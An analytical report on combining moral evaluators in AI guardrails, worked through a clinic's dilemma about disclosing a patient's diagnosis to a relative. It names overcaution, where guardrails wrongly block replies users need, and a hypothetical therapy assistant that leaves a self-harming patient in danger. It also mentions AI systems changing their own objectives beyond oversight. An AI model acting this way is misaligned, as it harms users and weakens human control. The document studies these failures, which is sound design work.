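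A constraint solver then looked for the four answers that contradicted the least total weight of comments. The solver's task doesn't link the four answers, so this amounts to a separate weighted vote on each. A fixed decision tree turns the answers into a verdict. The poster is not at fault if there was no unjustified harm, but is at fault if the harm was intentional. For accidental harm, the verdict depends on empathy and apology. This is the premise-based method from the discussion of the discursive dilemma, with weights for quality.

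The method overturned the popular verdict in 372 of the 600 cases (62%). The popular verdict was the label on the highest-rated comment, so the figure doesn't compare weighted voting with a majority of commenters. Most of the changes went from "not at fault" to "at fault". Munir and colleagues attribute this to better reasoning, but the decision tree may also contribute, because it labels the poster at fault for any intentional and unjustified harm, however small.

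Three people judged 50 of the posts without seeing the popular verdict or the solver's intermediate answers, and the method's verdicts matched theirs 86% of the time. This is better evidence than the 62% figure, which measures only how often two methods differ. But 50 posts is a small sample, and a guardrail that became stricter in the same way might block many replies that users needed.

### The jury theorem and shared errors

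The hope that several evaluators will correct one another has a mathematical basis in the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose that a question has a correct answer, that an odd number n of voters each have the same probability p of getting it right, and that their errors are independent. A majority is then right with probability:

P(n) = sum, from k = (n + 1)/2 to n, of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If p is above one half, P(n) rises towards 1 as n grows. If p is below one half, it falls towards 0:

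| Each voter's accuracy | Majority of 3 | Majority of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 95% |
| 40% | 35% | 21% |

A panel of ethical theories doesn't meet these conditions. The theorem requires voters who are trying to answer the same question, but each evaluator is meant to report what its own theory implies. Even if the theories are treated as fallible guides to the moral truth, nobody can measure how often deontology, for example, is right. The theorem applies better to a panel of models that all apply the same theory, or to factual questions such as whether the sister already has her own test result.

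Even there, the errors must be independent, and language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions with known answers. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the correct answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a vote cannot identify which one.

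Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the effect for language models that judge other systems' outputs. Among ten judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. The ten together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula gives the same figure. With n judges and an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is:

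n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, which is about 4.8 when ρ is 0.21. Fifteen judges would be equivalent to about 3.8 independent ones, and a hundred to about 4.6.

Using better models doesn't make the judges more independent. Hossain and colleagues found stronger correlations among the most accurate judges, even when those judges came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models make more similar errors, as do models with the same developer or base architecture.

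Evaluators for different theories often share a base model. Takeshita and colleagues built all three of theirs on DeBERTa-v3, and An and Du started each of theirs from the same version of Qwen3-4B. Such evaluators may apply different theories to the same misreading of a case. Suppose each of the clinic's three evaluators misreads one enquiry in ten. If the errors are independent, at least two evaluators will misread the same enquiry 2.8% of the time. If the errors all come from the shared base model, all three will misread the same 10% of enquiries, and their agreement about the facts will be no better evidence than one evaluator's reading.

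Hossain and colleagues found that the best voting method depends on whether most judges share an error or only a small group does. They recommend using trusted examples to choose the method before applying it to new data. A designer can collect such examples for factual questions, but in a real conflict between ethical theories, someone would first have to decide which answers to trust. That decision requires the moral judgement the voting method was supposed to supply.

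### What deliberation does to the scores

Some designs let evaluators discuss a case before they score it. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested whether discussion changes the scores in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*. They gave six language models moral dilemmas and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it was to break a moral norm for the greater good. In one condition each model worked alone, and in the other two or three copies of it discussed the dilemma for six rounds and tried to agree.

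In personal dilemmas, where someone must directly harm one person to help others, the groups gave higher ratings than the models did alone. The estimated shift was 0.594 in log-odds, so the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as great in a group. Ratings rose for all six models, although GPT-4.1's rose clearly only in groups of three. In impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that will kill one person to save many, ratings did not change significantly.

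Every member of a group was a copy of the same model, so the shift can't come from exposure to a different ethical theory. Longer reasoning might explain part of the shift, because a group produces more text before its final rating than a model working alone. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since two of the six models were reasoning models, which already think at length before answering.

Groups of people shift in the same direction, but apparently for a different reason. An earlier study found that people become more sensitive to consequences in groups. Keshmirian and colleagues found that the language models became less sensitive to norms in some cases and more impartial between strangers and friends in others. The lower sensitivity to norms is more worrying for a guardrail, because a deontological evaluator is included to take norms into account.

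The clinic's question resembles these dilemmas because D wrongs the patient to protect the sister. Suppose a discussion lowers the deontological score for D from 0.80 to 0.45 and changes nothing else. D's mean falls from 0.42 to about 0.30, and the max-risk rule no longer blocks it, even though the credence in deontology is still 0.35. Collecting scores before any discussion would prevent this.

*The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, by Todorov, Müller and colleagues, compared votes before and after a debate. Five different models considered 1,000 dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes. They voted privately, and if they disagreed, they debated for up to five rounds. They ended up unanimous in 947 cases. On average, the decisions after debate were further from the preferences of people who had answered similar dilemmas in the Moral Machine experiment (a distance of 0.315) than the private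 votes were (0.209).

The change was largest for the choice between humans and animals, where the distance rose from 0.030 to 0.368. People usually spare humans but not always, and after debate the models came closer to always sparing them. On gender, by contrast, debate brought the models closer to people's preferences, reducing the distance from 0.112 to 0.005.

Debate may not explain all of the extra distance. The first figure pools 5,000 votes, which preserves the models' disagreements, while the second uses one decision per dilemma. Combining several votes into one decision makes preferences look more extreme even without discussion. If five models each independently spare the humans 80% of the time, a majority of them does so 94% of the time. It would be fairer to compare the decisions after debate with the majority of the private votes. Matching average human preferences is also a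 limited standard, since the average person can be wrong.

### Which rules have faced the same cases

These studies and those in earlier sections include several direct comparisons of rules, but the rules often combine something other than ethical theories:

| Comparison | What the rules combined | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| MEC and each evaluator alone (Takeshita and colleagues) | Three theory-based evaluators | Everyday commonsense judgements |
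| Reliability weighting and a simple average (Yuan and colleagues) | Several models' scores for one theory | Reddit disputes |
| Weighted votes on premises and the top comment (Munir and colleagues) | People's comments | 600 disputed posts |
| Pooled votes and decisions after debate (Todorov and colleagues) | Five models' choices | 1,000 driving dilemmas |
| Sum and Nash product (Moore and colleagues) | Values for and against an action | 98,694 cases |
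| Approval thresholds and veto cores (Dong and colleagues) | People's or countries' rankings | Five datasets |
| Nash voting and variance voting (Ecoffet and Lehman) | Two theories written as formulas | Trolley problems on a grid |

The first comparison comes closest to a guardrail with theory-based evaluators. Using one evaluator alone is equivalent to My Favourite Theory with that evaluator's theory as the favourite, so the test compares MEC with a rival rule, but on cases where the theories seldom conflict. Only the gridworld agents combined conflicting theories under two different rules, and they used exact formulas instead of trained evaluators. Xu compared a one-judge veto with a majority vote, but for fact-checking.

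None of these studies compares the max-risk rule, a credence-weighted mean, the Borda rule and a median on the same theory-based scores. The worked examples show that these rules can give different results for the clinic's three replies, but one invented case can't show how often that would happen in practice.

Existing sets of dilemmas would be a poor way to compare rules for combining verdicts. In 509 of An and Du's 680 scenarios, all three theories favour the same action, so every rule that respects unanimity chooses it. The other 171 offer only two actions, so with equal credences, plurality voting, the Borda rule and normalisation over the available options all choose the action that two of the three theories favour. Only rules that use the size or level of the theories' scores could choose differently.

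A more informative test would use cases with at least three replies and record each evaluator's scores before any discussion. Collecting the scores would be most of the work, since a designer could then apply every rule to them with little extra effort. Even without agreed answers, the test could measure how often each rule blocks replies that all the theories permit and how often a harmless rewording changes its decision, though it couldn't show which rule is morally best.

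## Designs that mix vetoes, weighing and referral to people

A guardrail can combine vetoes and weighing in two stages. First, any evaluator can veto a reply by scoring it above a high level v. The guardrail then picks the remaining reply with the lowest credence-weighted mean score. The aim is to reserve vetoes for grave objections and settle ordinary disagreements by weighing.

In the clinic case, the highest scores are 0.80 for D (disclose), 0.45 for H (hint) and 0.90 for W (withhold). With v at 0.85, the guardrail removes only W, then chooses D because its mean of 0.42 is lower than H's 0.45. With v at 0.75, it removes both D and W, leaving only H. The scores and credences are the same both times, so the different choice is due to the change in v, the veto level.

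If v is at least 0.45 but below 0.80, the veto leaves only H, so there is nothing to weigh. If v is 0.80 or higher, the result is D, which has the lowest mean of the three replies and would be chosen without the veto.

A veto can matter more if the second stage uses a different rule. Under the Borda rule, W wins when all three replies are available. If consequentialism vetoes W, which it ranks last, then D, which it ranks first, beats H by 0.65 credence to 0.35.

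Small errors also have large effects near the veto level. With v at 0.75, a deontological score of 0.76 removes D and a score of 0.74 lets it win, although the difference changes D's mean by only 0.007. A designer can make v less arbitrary by listing the wrongs that should justify a veto and then checking how the evaluators score them.

### Fixed priorities and context triggers

A designer can also decide in advance which guardrail takes priority in a conflict. Šekrst, McHugh and Rodriguez Cefalù, two of whom work for the guardrail software vendor Preamble, compare several ways to do this in *AI Ethics by Design* (2024). They represent each guardrail as a vector, and a dot product of −1 between two vectors means complete opposition.

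One proposal is to use weighted averaging for most conflicts, but to switch to a strict order of precedence when two guardrails are completely opposed. Averaging can make such guardrails cancel out, leaving the system "ethically blind".

In the clinic case, one can subtract the mean from each evaluator's three scores and scale the result to length 1. The dot product of the consequentialist and deontological vectors is then about −0.986. If the clinic ranks deontology first, a switching threshold of −0.95 makes the guardrail follow deontology and pick W, while a threshold of −0.99 makes it average the scores and pick D. The threshold therefore determines whether the assistant reveals a diagnosis, though few people reading a settings file would realise this.

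Šekrst and colleagues acknowledge that an order of precedence can let a weakly held view override a strongly held one. If virtue ethics came first, its slight preference for W over D would decide the clinic case, despite the consequentialist evaluator's strong preference for D.

They also propose letting the context determine which guardrail applies. Privacy might take precedence when a request involves sensitive personal information, and transparency when it involves public accountability. The clinic might have one trigger for health records and another for danger to a third party. The sister's question would set off both, and the outcome could depend on which one the software checks first.

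Šekrst and colleagues expect a single user's values to conflict only rarely. But a clinic that cares about both confidentiality and relatives' health faces such a conflict whenever a relative asks a question like the sister's. The designer of its guardrail should write down the moral reason for each priority and trigger, and log which priority or trigger decided each case, so that clinicians can object.

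### Prioritised reasons in GRACE

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, also use priorities, but they rank specific reasons instead of whole theories. Their design, GRACE, wraps an existing AI agent in three modules:

- The moral module works out which types of action are permissible.
- The decision-making module, which contains the original agent, picks the most useful action of a permissible type.
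- The guard blocks any action that doesn't belong to a permissible type.

The moral module uses rules of the form "if this fact holds, that is a reason to do this" instead of adding up scores. A priority order ranks the rules but may leave some unranked. When two rules conflict, the higher-ranked one wins. If neither outranks the other, GRACE permits both types of action. A "moral advisor", who could be a person or a committee, corrects the rules after mistakes.

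Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary therapy assistant. It starts with a rule to protect private information and a higher-ranked rule to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. GRACE then works as follows:

1. The patient's location is private, so the privacy rule applies. The patient hasn't expressed a wish, so the other rule doesn't.
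2. The assistant can't send help without revealing the location, so it does nothing. The guard allows this because doing nothing reveals nothing.
3. The moral advisor objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable harm.
4. The moral module adds a rule to report foreseeable harm and ranks it above the privacy rule.

Next, a patient sends the same message but asks the assistant not to intervene. Reporting harm now outranks privacy, but nothing ranks it against the patient's wishes. GRACE therefore permits the assistant either to report the danger or to respect the request. In the example, the decision-making module chooses to call for help because that best fits its goal of providing therapy. The guard then checks that the call goes to an emergency number.

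This design lets people see which rule caused a failure and change it, which is much harder to do from a mean of 0.42. But the correction comes only after the assistant has left a patient in danger. I also worry less about GRACE leaving conflicts open than about it handing them to the module that pursues the product's goals.

 An assistant built mainly to keep users satisfied might respect the patient's request and leave them in danger.

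The same three rules would not settle the clinic's case. The diagnosis is private, the patient wants it kept from the family, and the sister faces a foreseeable harm. Reporting harm outranks privacy but not the patient's wish, so GRACE would permit both D and W. Its verdict on H would depend on whether a hint counts as reporting the harm, following the patient's wish, or both. Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that matching actions to types can be difficult. They have two proof-of-concept implementations and are building a full version, which they plan to evaluate.

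### Disagreement as a reason to refer

A guardrail can treat disagreement between its evaluators as a sign that a case needs more care. One simple measure of disagreement is the range, the highest score minus the lowest. In the clinic case, the range is 0.70 for both D and W, and 0 for H. When the preferred reply has a wide range, the guardrail could ask for confirmation, narrow the action or refer the case to a person, much as MAS-Guard does with its graded verdicts.

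Confirmation helps only if it comes from someone entitled to give it. The sister is using the assistant, but she can't waive the patient's confidentiality. Narrowing the action might mean offering her an appointment to discuss her own health, without implying that the clinic knows anything about her family. Referral would send the question to a clinician.

Scores can have a narrow range even when a reply is unsafe. Three scores of 0.95 have a range of 0, and so do three identical scores based on the same misreading. The guardrail therefore also needs to check how high the scores are. A wide range can also come from a factual disagreement, so the reviewer should see what each evaluator assumed.

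Reviewers can quickly fall behind. If the clinic gets 2,000 enquiries a day and refers 5% of them, reviewers receive 100 cases a day. At six minutes a case, a single reviewer working seven hours clears 70, so the backlog grows by 30 a day. After ten working days, 300 cases are waiting, and a new case joining the queue waits more than four working days for review.

Waiting can itself be harmful, as the therapy example shows, so the designer can score referral as a fourth reply. Suppose a clinician can answer the sister today, and the consequentialist, deontological and virtue evaluators score referral at 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20. Its weighted mean is 0.22, the lowest of the four. If the reviewers are away for a month, the consequentialist score might rise to 0.85. The weighted mean would then be 0.46, and the system would choose D again. These scores leave out the reviewer's time, so the designer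 should add a penalty for it, or the system will choose referral too often.

### Hard choices and indecision

Some choices may stay difficult even without any uncertainty. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2026) discusses incommensurable options, where neither is better and they aren't equally good either. The standard example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and caring for his mother.

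Philosophers test for incommensurability by slightly improving one of two options. If the options were exactly equal, the improvement would settle the choice. The student would probably still be torn if he could contribute slightly more to the war, so his options weren't equal.

A system that gives every option a single number can't represent this relation, because two numbers are either equal or one is higher. Wang argues that measuring a model's uncertainty doesn't help, because a model can also split its probabilities evenly when it lacks information or when two options are equally good.

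Wang suggests using several scoring models with slightly different weights. If they all choose the same option, the system has a preference. If they disagree, the choice is hard. The clinic can try this by moving credence between consequentialism and deontology while keeping virtue ethics at 0.25:

| Consequentialism | Deontology | D | H | W | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.490 | 0.450 | 0.435 | W |
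| 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.455 | 0.450 | 0.470 | H |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.420 | 0.450 | 0.505 | D |

Each set of weights leads to a different reply. Lowering all of D's scores by 0.01 doesn't produce agreement, because the first set still leads to W. By this test, the choice between D and W is hard. But the result depends on how widely the designer varies the weights. If the weight on consequentialism stayed between 0.39 and 0.41, every set would lead to D.

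The table can also be read in two ways. If the weights are credences, the designer may not know which are right, and further thought could help. Wang considers a different situation, in which no precise set of weights is correct. The guardrail can't distinguish between these situations, but it could reasonably refer the case to a person in both.

Wang considers three ways an AI could respond to a hard choice. It could defer to a person, pick arbitrarily, or change its own objectives until it has a preference. Deferring doesn't work for a self-driving car, which has to make too many choices too quickly. An arbitrary pick is fine for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but not for a choice like the student's. Letting an AI change its own objectives could make them harder to track and control. A clinic's assistant can usually defer, since it seldom has to answer a question like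 the sister's within seconds.

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, found little sign that models from 2024 and 2025 recognised by themselves when to defer. They asked models which of two patients should get a kidney, based on details such as age, drinking habits and number of dependents. When they added the option of flipping a coin, people used it in most kinds of case, but the models rarely did. Changing the wording of the option, for example to "I need more information", made little difference.

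Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. With the coin option included, the best model's accuracy on new decisions rose from 45% to 66%. The models also started to give indecisive answers, but more than 60% of these came where the person had made a choice, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had been undecided.

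Some of those misses were probably unavoidable, because people differ over which cases leave them undecided. Current models may also do better. Still, a designer shouldn't assume that an evaluator will flag its own uncertain verdicts. Comparing scores from separate evaluators is a useful second check.

### Testing and tuning a rule

A team can choose between these designs by running them on the same cases and counting each design's mistakes. That requires labels for the correct verdicts, which are hard to get when reasonable people disagree. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, and only 10 assessed whether the verdicts were reasonable.

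Snoswell and colleagues would rather test whether verdicts fall within an acceptable range, have adequate justifications and stay consistent across similar cases. For a guardrail, this suggests three labels for test cases: "must block", "must permit" and "either is acceptable". Only cases with the first two labels can be wrongly permitted or wrongly blocked. The survey also found that nearly all the papers used tidy cases that highlight the morally relevant facts. The clinic should include real enquiries in its tests, because the important detail may be buried in a long message.

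The team then needs a cost for each kind of mistake. Here are invented results for 1,000 enquiries:

| Design | Wrongly permitted | Wrongly blocked | Referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-risk rule | 2 | 90 | 0 |
| Weighted mean | 12 | 20 | 0 |
| Two stages with referral | 4 | 25 | 60 |

Suppose a wrongful block has a penalty of 1, a referral 0.2 and a wrongful permission c. The total penalties are 2c + 90 for the max-risk rule, 12c + 20 for the mean and 4c + 37 for the two-stage design. The mean has the lowest total if c is below about 2.1, the two-stage design if c is between about 2.1 and 26.5, and the max-risk rule if c is above 26.5. If reviewers are scarce and a referral has a penalty of 1, the max-risk rule has the lowest total even at c = 10. The team should therefore agree on the penalties before it sees the results, or it may choose penalties that favour the design it already prefers.

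Sensitivity tests show how much a decision depends on numbers that nobody can justify precisely. Applying the two-stage design to the three sets of credences above gives these choices:

| Credence in consequentialism | No veto | Veto at 0.85 | Veto at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | W | H | H |
| 0.35 | H | H | H |
| 0.40 | D | D | H |

With the veto at 0.75, the choice no longer depends on the credences, but it does depend on the veto level, so the team has to vary both to test whether the choice is robust. It should also vary the scales, because doubling the deontological scores raises H's to 0.90, and a veto at 0.85 then removes all three replies.

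Designers also benefit from knowing what each component contributes. In *Do Your Guardrails Even Guard?*, Das Antar, Huan and Banovic estimate this for guardrails written as instructions in a model's prompt. Their method assigns each guardrail a probability of being switched on, tries many sets of these probabilities, and favours those that bring the model's outputs closer to expert labels or recorded outcomes. An estimated probability well above 0.5 means the guardrail is helping, while one well below 0.5 means it is harmful or redundant.

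They tested the method with GPT-4o on two tasks, using the F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect:

| Guardrails | Judging résumés | Predicting reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Best fixed combination | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Switched on at random, using the estimated probabilities | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The method correctly rejected a guardrail that gave deliberately bad advice about résumés. It also rejected some guardrails that worked well alone but overlapped with a better one.

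The last row of the table is puzzling because the random switching doesn't depend on the case, so on average it shouldn't beat the best fixed combination. Chance variation may explain the difference. The method also compares overall proportions when it estimates the probabilities. If half the résumés are good, a model that labels half of them good matches perfectly, even if it labels the wrong half. A team that adapts the method should compare the answers case by case.

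The reoffending task shows why the labels matter. The method rejected instructions to ignore a defendant's name, gender and ethnicity because they didn't improve agreement with the records. But agreement with past records can't settle whether a system should ignore ethnicity, which is a moral question. Das Antar and colleagues say that where people disagree about the goals, the main challenge is to define what the system should aim for.

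With only three ethical evaluators, a team can remove each one in turn and rescale the remaining credences. In the clinic case, the weighted mean still picks D if the virtue or deontological evaluator is removed, but removing the consequentialist one changes the choice to W. Repeating this over many cases would show whether an evaluator ever changes a decision, and whether the changes are improvements.

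### What leading developers have published

Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, includes hard constraints, such as never giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack. Lawfare describes the constitution as grounded in virtue ethics and practical judgement instead of rigid rules.

This combination loosely resembles a two-stage design, with fixed limits first and judgement afterwards. But a hard constraint rules out a kind of act, whereas the clinic's veto depends on an evaluator's score. Practical judgement also isn't an aggregation rule in the sense used here, because nobody could use it to calculate the winning reply from the clinic's table.

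OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. In a post about the document, OpenAI says that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". When it is unclear how to apply the Model Spec, its preamble should help settle the matter.

OpenAI's concern also applies to credences. A company that gave consequentialism a credence of 0.40 in every conversation would be taking a moral position on behalf of all its users. A clinic that did the same would be doing so for far fewer people, whom it could consult first.
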